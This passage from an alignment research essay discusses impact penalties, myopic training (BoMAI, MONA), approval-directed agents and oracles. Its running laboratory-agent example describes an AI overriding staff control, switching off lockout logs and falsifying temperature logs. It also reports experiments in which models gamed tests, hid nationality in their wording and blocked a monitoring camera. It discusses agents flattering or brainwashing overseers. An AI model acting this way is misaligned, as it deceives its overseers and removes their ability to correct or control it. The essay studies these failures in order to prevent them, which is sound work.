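With the same starting point (λ = 0) and step size (0.1) and a target of 5%, the laboratory agent would choose the override for its first 13 orders. It would then take two shortcuts before λ rose above 1.33, and afterwards about one every 20 orders. One successful override may be enough to end the staff's control, and Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to rare catastrophes. The method also needs accurate reports of violations. If nobody noticed the shortcuts, λ would fall below 1.2 in about 50 orders and the agent would return to the override.

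### With a learned world model

A brain-like agent could generate for itself much of what the early experiments got from a simulator. Its planner can imagine taking an action, imagine doing nothing, and follow both futures over any time span. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that uses imagined situations this way and penalizes an action if it looks worse than the stepwise baseline. The penalty applies only to negative effects, so an agent that gained power by disabling its stop button might not be penalized.

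The imagined comparison is hard to check. After the laboratory agent ships an order, its world model can learn from what happened, but nobody sees what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that moment. The model can correct its estimate of that outcome only indirectly, by learning from other occasions when the agent was idle.

The penalty is also hard to compute. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. Attainable utility needs fewer estimates, but an agent with three plans, the option of doing nothing and 30 auxiliary goals still has 120 values to estimate for a single decision. Its ordinary value function does not provide them, because that function learns from the agent's own reward and behavior, while the penalty depends on how well the agent *could* do at goals it never pursues. In SafeLife, the researchers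 trained the auxiliary value function first and then froze it. In an agent that keeps learning, frozen estimates would go out of date with each new skill, but continually updated estimates would keep changing what counts as impact.

Because the agent does not know the exact state of the world, the impact term in Nayebi's design uses the agent's beliefs to compare the average value of each auxiliary utility before and after an action. It assumes that the world would stay the same if the agent did nothing, which suits the single round of his game. In a working laboratory, the same comparison would penalize the agent for solvent that its colleagues used.

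The auxiliary goals also depend on the agent's concepts, which change as it learns. A variable that once stood for a full bottle on the shelf may later respond to a label that makes a bottle look full. Lindner and colleagues warn that if an advanced system can change its own description of the world, designers would have no control over how detailed that description is.

They also expect an agent that predicts better to be more inclined to do nothing, because small actions have many distant consequences and a better model predicts more of them. If improved predictions added 8 to the impact of all three laboratory plans, then at λ = 1.5 the standard plan would score 10 − 12 = −2, and the agent would leave the order undone. Lowering λ to make it act would also reduce the penalty for serious damage, unless the measure could separate changes that matter from those that don't. Making that distinction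 would require some of the knowledge about values that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

An impact penalty in the reward module, like the deduction for locking out the button, would come too late to stop the first override, and it would train only an aversion to measured impact. If the planner subtracted the penalty instead, the agent would search for plans whose impact its model underestimates. Turner and colleagues note that their SafeLife agents could still make serious mistakes during training, and a brain-like agent is always in training.

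### Byrnes's objections

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes asks whether these ideas could keep a brain-like AGI from manipulating people. Changing what a person wants has unusually large effects, which gives some reason to hope so, but Byrnes objects that plain facts can have such effects too. If the laboratory agent truthfully reports that last month's batch was contaminated, the staff may recall every shipment. A penalty on impact would discourage this report as strongly as a lie with the same consequences.

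The researcher Max Harms had suggested a related stopgap, which penalizes an AI for changing a person's values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. In the comments on the essay, he replied that he meant only basic values, not the plans that serve them. The AI may tell someone that the store is closed, even though this changes the person's plan to go there, but it should not change how much the person cares about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes added a note saying that he might have overstated his criticism, but he still thought the stopgap would not help him, because he has no good idea how to give a brain-like AGI such an abstract motive.

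Harms applies an inaction baseline to a person's mind, which brings back the problem of offsetting. He would allow the pig stories if they were needed to counteract some other pressure and keep his values closer to what they would have been without the AI. An agent following this rule would have a reason to reverse any change of heart that its earlier help had caused.

Byrnes briefly objects to attainable utility preservation because he thinks it treats agents as freely choosing what to do, when in fact their decisions have causes. "Attainable" refers to what an agent could get if it chose to pursue a goal, but a good enough world model predicts what it will choose. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that the better one can model a person, the less sense it makes to speak of that person's agency, so continual learning would make the problem worse.

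Several commenters doubted that such concepts need free will. One pointed to control theory, where a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal toward zero. Byrnes agreed that well-defined concepts of this kind exist and overlap with the everyday ones, but doubted that any of them separates manipulation from good advice.

The objection seems weak when the penalty concerns the agent's own abilities. Q_i is the highest return that the agent's model predicts for any course of action, and every planner has to evaluate courses of action it will not take. Byrnes was also looking for a way to prevent manipulation, not to protect solvent. His objection has more force if the penalty is meant to protect what people can achieve. If the agent talked staff out of wanting to press the stop button, they could still press it, so a measure of what they can attain would show no loss.

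## Myopic objectives

Many of the things that make an agent dangerous benefit it only later. Money, allies and a copy of itself on the internet do little for the laboratory agent today, but over the following months they could be worth more to it than any order. Impact penalties try to offset such gains by reducing the agent's reward. A myopic objective instead shortens the period over which reward counts, so that the agent has no time to benefit from them.

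Researchers use "myopic" for three different properties. One is a short reward horizon, which programmers can give an agent by choosing a low discount factor. Suppose the laboratory agent can service a pump today, which lowers its reward by 2 today and raises it by 10 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0, servicing the pump scores −2, so the agent leaves the pump alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, it scores −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so the agent services the pump.

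They can also train the agent without passing credit from one step back to earlier ones, so that each decision is trained only on its own signal. That signal may still reflect the future. If a supervisor expects the service to be worth 8 tomorrow and adds 8 to today's reward, servicing the pump scores 6, so the agent does it even though tomorrow's reward is never credited to today's decision.

Finally, "myopic" can describe what the trained agent wants. The supervised agent might want only a good rating today, or it might have come to want working pumps next month. Either agent would service the pump, but only the second has a reason to stop the staff from closing the laboratory. Conversely, a simple trial-and-error learner trained with a discount factor of 0.9 may service pumps out of habit, without predicting tomorrow.

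### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent, BoMAI, that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI plans only for the rewards of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of those rewards, so power outside the room is useless to it.

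To learn, the agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, capped at 1. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent consults the mentor less and less, and that in the long run it gets at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, for instance by proposing groundbreaking cancer research, but present this as speculation.

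The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world, and no real computer could run it. To address a gap in the intuitive argument for safety, Cohen and colleagues restrict the agent's world models and add an assumption, and even then they conclude only that the agent is probably unambitious in the limit.

The operator judges work that no program can score, and Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator's judgment as a safety measure. Within an episode, the agent still has a reason to make a weak proposal look convincing. If the operator then carries out the proposal, any harm comes after the rewards have ended, so the agent has no reason to cause or avoid it.

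### MONA: one step at a time

An agent that handles orders has to act, see what happens and act again, so nobody can keep it behind a door until the rewards are settled. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single step and let an overseer supply the long view. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training teaches the agent to maximize its return. MONA teaches it to maximize, at each step,

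r(t+1) + A(t+1)

Here A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the action led to.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy of two or more steps. Suppose the laboratory agent can switch off the log that records lockouts, for a reward of −1 today, so that the override earns 20 tomorrow instead of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary training scores this strategy at −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, against 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 for leaving the log on and taking the shortcut. Under MONA, switching off the log scores −1 unless the overseer sees some use in it, and leaving it on scores 0. The overseer does not need to suspect that the agent is preparing an override. But if the log were offline anyway, the override would earn 20 in a single step, and MONA would prevent it only if the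 overseer recognized it and lowered its score.

Farquhar and colleagues used causal diagrams to prove a general theorem that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the overseer's opinion of that action, but not any later state or reward.

### Tests of MONA

The researchers tried MONA in three settings, using the same rewards as ordinary training. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The ordinarily trained model got more measured reward than the MONA model, but the MONA model's code did better on held-out tests. The researchers had told the model that it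 was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training, so the size of the difference may not carry over to normal use.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone, so the penalty had not caused the hiding.

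The third setting is a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. With a horizon of one step and a perfect overseer, the agent did the task as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise at least one horizon gave good results without cheating. The researchers could see where cheating began, but designers who cannot detect it would not know when to stop lengthening the horizon.

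The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the outcome after a frozen model finished the task. The trained model learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summary, and nationality again determined the decisions. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, as it does for approval-directed agents.

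MONA cannot prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. The designers must keep each step small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent. An agent may also cheat over several steps for reasons that its reward training did not create. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, which people can still monitor and correct.

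*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackages the grid world so that researchers can swap in different overseers. For the original comparison, Heath used data released by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then trained agents with learned classifiers as overseers, and the best agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

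This is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to cheat. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath's overseer also learned to recognize cheating and lowered its approval accordingly, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to recognize cheating.

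### Learners that invest in the future anyway

A learner can also act to raise its future reward when its reward horizon is zero. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they will later receive. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting readers better or by making readers easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough training.

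Their test has an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect, and a standard learner that adjusts its policy directly did so.

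The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favored those that had prepared good conditions for themselves. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without this selection. An agent that keeps repeating its last action mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating. It therefore mostly sees a reward of −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and may never learn that defecting gives a higher immediate reward.

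Krueger and colleagues countered this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that another learner inherits the results of each action. Rotation reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most of their tests, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Rotation did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

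A company could unintentionally set up the same kind of selection. Suppose it runs ten laboratory agents, each trained only on the current day's reward, and at the end of every month it replaces the two least productive with copies of the two most productive. This would favor agents that happen to service their pumps or switch off their logs.

### In an agent that plans and keeps learning

The value function of a brain-like agent normally passes later reward back to earlier steps, so the decision to switch off the log gradually gains the value of tomorrow's override. Programmers can prevent this by leaving the next state's value (γ·V′) out of the temporal-difference rule at the boundary between steps. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) describes such a rule for a similar scheme, in which the agent thinks in a closed environment and proposes a real-world step.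 People sometimes examine the proposal before anyone carries it out, and their rating changes only what the agent learned since its previous proposal.

The planner needs its own limit on how far ahead it counts rewards. The laboratory agent may already have learned, from days when the log was down, that the override then earns 20. A planner that adds up predicted rewards over two days would score switching off the log at −1 + 20 = 19 and the shortcut at 14, even if training had never passed credit from one day to the next. A planner that looks only one step ahead has to rely on the overseer's foresight.

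Continual learning also makes it harder to say where an episode ends. BoMAI shows that an agent can keep learning facts across episodes as long as it plans within one, but this relies on the door. The laboratory never resets. Even if the programmers stop counting reward every evening, the next day's stock, the state of the pumps and what the staff believe all depend on what the agent did the day before, as in the game against its own previous action. An agent with an email account can also leave messages for itself outside the laboratory.

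Even if every limit works, the world model still predicts what will happen next month, and Byrnes expects the agent to come to care about some of what it predicts. To guess how people will rate a step, the agent has to consider what they expect the step to lead to, and their expectations usually match its own. A prediction that things will go well next month is therefore a sign of a good rating, and the value function can learn to favor it. Training would discourage the agent from sacrificing today's rating for a later gain, but in ordinary work the longer-term desire helps the agent earn today's rating, so training strengthens it. Byrnes worries about a novel situation where the longer-term desire conflicts with earning a good rating, and a capable agent succeeds at something harmful on its first attempt, before any correction arrives.

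Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this, since they claim only that reward training no longer encourages multi-step cheating. They also found that a grid-world agent that initially blocked the camera stopped doing so when they trained it with MONA. Training can correct such an agent many times, but an agent that wants to escape may need to act on that desire only once.

### What a myopic agent can get done

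Byrnes agrees that rating steps in advance would keep people from accidentally rewarding small grabs for power. His stronger objection is that the agent would be too weak to matter. He compares it to an employee who, before sending each email, is sure that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email, and who therefore doesn't care whether anyone replies.

In one of his examples, an agent designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the most useful next step, but an overseer who has not followed the project cannot tell. Since the agent cares only about her rating, it will choose this step only if she rates it above every useless proposal that looks similar. Suppose the useful proposal is worth 2, a thousand others are worth 0, and her ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The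 highest rating among the useless proposals will average about 3.2, so the useful one will usually be rated lower.

Byrnes finds a similar difficulty with proposals to gather information. For example, an agent might ask for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The overseer can check whether she would be unsure of the rule herself, but not whether the agent is. The agent would also never make a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

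*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* extends the argument to any AGI without preferences about the world weeks or months ahead. It argues that it is hard to get things done without wanting them done, so even if a company built such an AGI, a less careful competitor would overtake it with one that has long-term goals. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* warns that developers may give up the MONA-like features of present reward training to make their AIs more capable.

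Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method probably could not discover move 37, but they think a MONA agent could still be strongly superhuman. They proved that if approval equals the true value of taking the action and then continuing as an expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Since judging a plan is easier than inventing one, they expect overseers to approve good steps they could not have found themselves. Training can also use judgments that take a lot of time and work, including whole research projects. But the theorem assumes exact approval, so it does not cover the case of the thousand proposals. An overseer who knew the project well enough to cut her errors to a fifth would usually pick the right proposal, but Byrnes doubts that anyone could do this without redoing much of the work.

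The argument about competition also depends on the competitor's agent being better at what people want. In the coding test, ordinary training produced higher measured reward but worse code. Ordinary training would keep its advantage where the measure is hard to cheat, as in Go, and could lose it where the agent can influence how people judge its work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest MONA for cases where people cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures and do not trust their monitors to find them. They liken training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

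Some useful work also fits within a single step. An agent can draft a proof, review a design or propose an experiment, and a person can examine the result before anyone acts on it. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends supervising the reasoning itself in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where developers have no outcomes to train on. For example, a competitor training on outcomes could not reward an agent for an accurate forecast of the climate in 2060 until that year.

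## Approval-directed agents

MONA trains an agent on an overseer's opinion of each step, but the trained agent may still learn to pursue something else. In the 2010s, Paul Christiano proposed that an agent consult such an opinion every time it chooses an action. His *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, describes a person named Hugh who oversees an agent named Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

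Suppose the laboratory agent has let a batch of reagent get too warm. It can report the mistake to its overseer, delaying the order by two days, or alter the temperature log so that the batch looks sound.

| Plan | Rating from the overseer as she is now, if she understood the plan | Rating she would give afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Report the mistake | 6 | 6 |
| Alter the log | 1 | 9 |

An agent that wants the highest later rating alters the log, because the overseer will then see a perfect delivery. An approval-directed agent reports the mistake, because it considers only what the overseer thinks of falsifying the log, whether or not she would ever discover it. An agent with the goal of prompt deliveries would choose based on the outcome and alter the log regardless of what she thought.

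### What the overseer contributes

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge of the two limits its decisions. In chess, the agent would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano still expected such agents to be useful, because the agent predicts the overseer's ratings. The overseer doesn't have to rate anything himself, so one person can oversee many agents. The agent can also predict what the overseer would conclude after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, or what he would say about small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next. Christiano preferred a few hours of thought to a very long time, since a person who reflected for years might change priorities or become convinced that the world is a simulation.

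The overseer also has to use the rating scale carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected score of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for a safe crossing and 0.9 for waiting, the expected score for driving is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so Arthur waits.

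Christiano's main argument for safety is that mistakes do little harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh can notice and correct. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error. Arbital's *Act based agents* extends the argument to any agent that follows its user's short-term preferences about what to do next, for example by doing what the user would do. Even a poor model of people predicts that they would not approve of being killed or manipulated. Christiano thinks a wide range of interpretations of a user's wishes are close enough to the correct one, because an agent with any of them will ask the user what to do.

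Christiano noted an exception, in which the programmers accidentally specify a different but rational overseer. That overseer would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, since Hugh would otherwise find the bug and replace it. He thought this case unlikely, because a failed attempt to describe Hugh will probably not describe another mind of equal ability.

### Judging plans by the present overseer

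Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, connected the proposal to wireheading in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An agent that judges plans by its current utility function solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. But if that function measures how much a person likes the results, the agent can still manipulate the person, which Demski calls the hard problem. Approval direction applies the same remedy to the hard problem and judges plans by the person's current approval.

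| What the agent tries to raise | How it can cheat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The output of its utility function | Rewrite the function | Judge each plan by the function as it is now |
| A person's rating | Deceive or brainwash the person | Judge each plan by the person as they are now |

Demski saw two difficulties with the lower row. The agent needs a learned model of the person's judgment, and it is unclear why anyone should trust that model. An agent that chooses actions by approval must also compete with agents that plan ahead.

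### A learned stand-in for the overseer

An overseer can't rate every plan by hand. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Byrnes notes that a person on a normal day considers several plans per second. At only one per second, the laboratory agent would consider 86,400 a day. An overseer who spent a minute on each could rate 480 in an eight-hour day, or one in 180. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer's ratings of the rest.

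Christiano's easiest case is a system that already answers questions in ordinary language. The programmers could ask it what Hugh would say about an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. A language model might provide something close to this, though its predictions would contain errors. Christiano was less comfortable with learning approval from examples alone, which is the usual situation for a brain-like agent that starts without labeled concepts.

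Labeled examples don't settle what "approval" refers to. Demski describes an agent that learns from labeled cases what counts as building a bridge. "Whatever people labeled as a bridge in this training set" fits the examples at least as well as the intended meaning. No further example can rule it out, because people would have to label the same case both positive and negative. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody does any labeling. This would require the agent to explain its learned model in terms people understand. Similarly, the laboratory agent's stand-in might learn "what the overseer typed into the rating form", which the agent can change by altering a log.

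Christiano's agent, Arthur, learns from ratings that his overseer, Hugh, may enter later, including ratings of actions Arthur did not take. In discussing the proposal, Christiano explained how this differs from maximizing the next reward. Suppose one action would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates that action 0.1 below another. A reward maximizer takes the first action because its net gain is 0.1. Arthur takes the other because he doesn't count the effect of his choice on Hugh's standards.

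The protection is incomplete, as the altered log shows. Let p be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that the overseer will believe a false log by the time she enters her ratings. The agent uses the same p for both plans. Reporting the mistake scores 6 whatever she believes, while altering the log scores

(1 − p)·1 + p·9 = 1 + 8p,

which is more than 6 if p is above 0.625. An agent that expects to be honest is therefore honest, but one that is nearly sure it will falsify the log has a reason to do so. A brain-like agent's world model predicts its own behavior, so a few earlier falsifications could raise p. Christiano suggested asking for the rating the overseer would give if the action never happened, which holds p at 0. He also suggested keeping each action too small to contain a whole scheme.

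The programmers of a brain-like agent would have to add this stand-in deliberately. The ordinary value function learns from the reward the agent receives, so if that reward is the later rating, it learns to score falsification at 9. The stand-in needs ratings that the overseer gives to plans before anyone carries them out, based on accurate descriptions. If the agent describes falsification as "bring the temperature log up to date", she may rate the plan highly. The dilemma over updating would also apply to the stand-in.

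### Plans the overseer cannot understand

Byrnes restates the competitiveness problem as a limit on what the overseer understands. In his example, an AI inventing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A stand-in that imitates the present overseer can't usefully evaluate this idea, because the overseer doesn't know what the phrase means. If she could judge only the results, she would be rating outcomes again.

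Christiano accepted that his agents have only as much foresight as their users, and argued that this is partly why they are safe. He thought users could keep up if they were not far behind the AI in ability, for example if they needed a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. They could also delegate the evaluation to people they trust and use other act-based agents as assistants. Since each improvement in the assistants would help people oversee the next, people and AI would grow more capable together. He meant this arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today.

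Christiano's research program for achieving this was Iterated Distillation and Amplification. A person working with several copies of an AI makes better decisions than either could alone, and a new AI learns to make those decisions directly. The new AI then replaces the old copies, and the process repeats. Byrnes doesn't think any of these algorithms would work very well, or that the resulting AIs would be powerful enough to cause or prevent much harm. A commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open research problem in mathematics, so arguments like this might also rule out things AI has already done. If so, an AI that learned from human text can go beyond what people know, though proofs are unusually easy to check.

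The same commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated overseer understands well enough to repeat the experiments. The AI must have formed any unfamiliar concept from other concepts, some of which may be closer to what she knows. If it could not explain the concept, she would be right to reject the plan. This would help the laboratory agent with a new reaction that takes forty ordinary steps. But its planner would have to pause for an explanation whenever it considered an unfamiliar idea, and most such ideas turn out not to be useful.

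### Is this still maximization?

Arthur chooses the action with the highest score, as a reward maximizer does. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Turner nevertheless called approval-directed agency "more robust" than designs in which an AI is uncertain about what people want. He argued that the agent does what a predictor recommends at each step instead of maximizing a signal over time. Seeking power for later use takes a very particular kind of policy, which he thought maximization reliably produces and prediction errors almost never do.

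A myopic agent has no reason to pursue long-term schemes unless the overseer approves of them. But it can still exploit the overseer's errors within a single choice, and Turner later rejected approval-directed agents that choose from a rich set of actions. If an agent aims for a high score from a judge, the best plan may be one that the judge scores wrongly.

This problem grows with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose the honest plan scores 6, the overseer would rate every dishonest plan 1, and the stand-in's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest score among three dishonest plans averages about 2.3, but among a million it averages about 8.3. The agent would then choose a dishonest plan, even if it doesn't dislike the overseer or look beyond the current step. Christiano's crater covers a model that is somewhat wrong everywhere, but a thorough search finds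 the places where the model is most wrong.

Christiano's answer was to make the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would decide which plans to consider and which calculations to do by predicting whether Hugh would approve. Hugh would not approve of Arthur searching for flaws in his ratings, so Arthur would not do it. Predicting Hugh's opinion also requires computation, so at some level the agent has to follow simple rules without consulting anyone. A critic saw no reason why this would avoid errors in the ratings instead of moving them down a level. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could work without goal-directed behavior inside it.

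Rohin Shah defended approval direction on different grounds, arguing that Turner's preferred agent, which has values of its own, also searches for plans that its values favor. Shah said he had no clear concept of the fault that would apply to approval-directed agents but not to Turner's example. Turner's distinction does have some content, because a person who wants to have fun will reject a plan if they see that it would only trick them into expecting fun, whereas an agent that wants a high prediction has no objection to the trick. In a brain-like agent, it would therefore matter whether the planner uses the stand-in to evaluate deliveries or learns to want high scores from it.

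### Pride as a human example

Byrnes wants to keep approval direction without the rest of Christiano's program, and he argues that people already use something like it. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who thinks honesty is important. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which immediately makes the plan unappealing, even though the real Hugh would be impressed later. Alex might still go through with it if other motives were strong enough.

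Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. A person's brain produces reward when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and negative reward when that person seems displeased. The predictors trained by this signal also respond to imagined people. Over time, thinking of oneself as honest comes to feel good in itself, which we experience as pride. Hugh's opinion counts because Alex admires him, so Hugh may be dead or fictional. The reward depends on what Alex believes Hugh values, even if the real Hugh lies constantly.

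In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding. He expects a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward to maximize pleasure ruthlessly, for instance by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval Reward would oppose this by making the AGI take pride in respecting people's preferences and following norms.

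*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also sketches how programmers might build the drive. They would have to find the variables in the world model that stand for human emotions, make the AGI use them when it attends to a person, and connect them to the reward module. Videos of people could teach the AGI sympathy, but it would need live conversations to experience approval, because the people in videos are not reacting to it. The programmers could choose whose approval counts by having the reward module recognize particular people on video.

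Byrnes supports some of his claims better than others. Common experience shows that some people keep to a standard even when they are sure nobody will find out, which is enough to show that a general intelligence can have such a motive. He hypothesizes that a specific innate reward produces this motive, and he calls his account of the brain circuit a sketch. Fear of discovery could explain part of the same behavior, as one commenter suggested when he noted that Hugh would turn against Alex if the truth came out. The claim that the mechanism would work in software is conjecture, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it would solve Demski's two difficulties.

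### Objections to imagined approval

One commenter could not think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy mainly for the imagined approval of historical or fictional characters. People who do this work mostly want approval from real people. He also asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good, since an imagined person gives no feedback.

Byrnes replied that he currently has little interest in what people mainly do. If a few people sometimes act from pride in a virtue, even when those they care about most will despise them for it, then a brain can do this and he can try to learn how. He doesn't intend to copy the human drive directly, and compares himself to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like one. His reply shows that the motive is possible but doesn't answer the question about correction.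 If the laboratory agent's imagined overseer drifted, contact with the real one could correct it, but that contact would also teach the agent which falsified logs she fails to notice.

The commenter also suspected that people who do good may depend on limits such as modest intelligence, which a competitor could remove from an AI. Byrnes agreed that the human example needs many caveats. He argued only that at least some people are improving the world's prospects and that an AGI need not resemble the average person. Another commenter added that a person with one body has to win others over to get anything done, while a powerful AI does not. This commenter also said that a group of AIs might seek one another's approval and drift away from human values together.

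In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes uses his own honesty to consider whether human-like social motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power. He is unusually careful about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and ashamed. A far more capable AI could find lies for which getting caught was hardly conceivable, and nothing would then restrain it. But Byrnes also fears being caught by people who would not mind the lie, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. This suggests that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that his fear of displeasing people is secondary. He concludes that some such motives can survive the imbalance, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

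### Flattery and manipulation

Later in 2026, Byrnes was more pessimistic about building an assistant around approval. He argues that an AGI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and that one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. An AGI that takes pride in being helpful may still flatter them, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing a disagreement.

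Having the present overseer judge plans addresses brainwashing more directly than it addresses flattery. Suppose the overseer has designed a faulty purification procedure, and the agent plans to tell her it is excellent. The stand-in for her judgment may predict a rating of 8, because she believes the procedure is excellent. If the plan stated that the procedure will fail, she would rate the praise 1 and a correction 7. The agent therefore has to predict what she would think if she knew what it knows, which is the informed judgment Christiano's definition requires. A stand-in trained on her everyday reactions would mostly learn how she responds to praise.

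Byrnes expects the same bias in an AGI that learns its virtues from someone it admires. Every instance of Hugh's approval includes Hugh expressing approval, but only some include honesty, so Byrnes thinks the AGI would end up wanting to impress Hugh. He has more hope for virtues that grow out of something the AGI already enjoys. An AGI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then to take pride in doing so itself. He thinks his own scruples about honesty came from such a process, and he would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

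Byrnes also considers whether an assistant that flatters people could still be useful on tasks whose results they can check. A laboratory, for example, could measure the purity of a batch whatever the assistant said about it. He doubts that any such task would protect the world from another developer's dangerous AI, which is the use he cares about most.

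## Counterfactual oracles

One reason to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is that people can check its answers before anyone acts on them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that oracles are safer than AIs that can act freely, but still not very safe, because people can be fooled by the answers or come to depend on them.

An oracle can also make its own answers come true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and a forecast of a fall comes true in the same way. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. It may also favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict, and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

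Suppose the laboratory agent works only as an oracle, and every month the staff ask it how many liters of solvent they will use. Without a forecast they use 40 liters on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a forecast of 40 doesn't change this. A forecast of 0 would make them think a delivery had failed and cancel their experiments, so they would use none. If the agent's score is 100 minus the square of its error, forecasting 40 earns 75 on average and forecasting 0 earns 100, so the agent forecasts 0.

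### Scoring only unread answers

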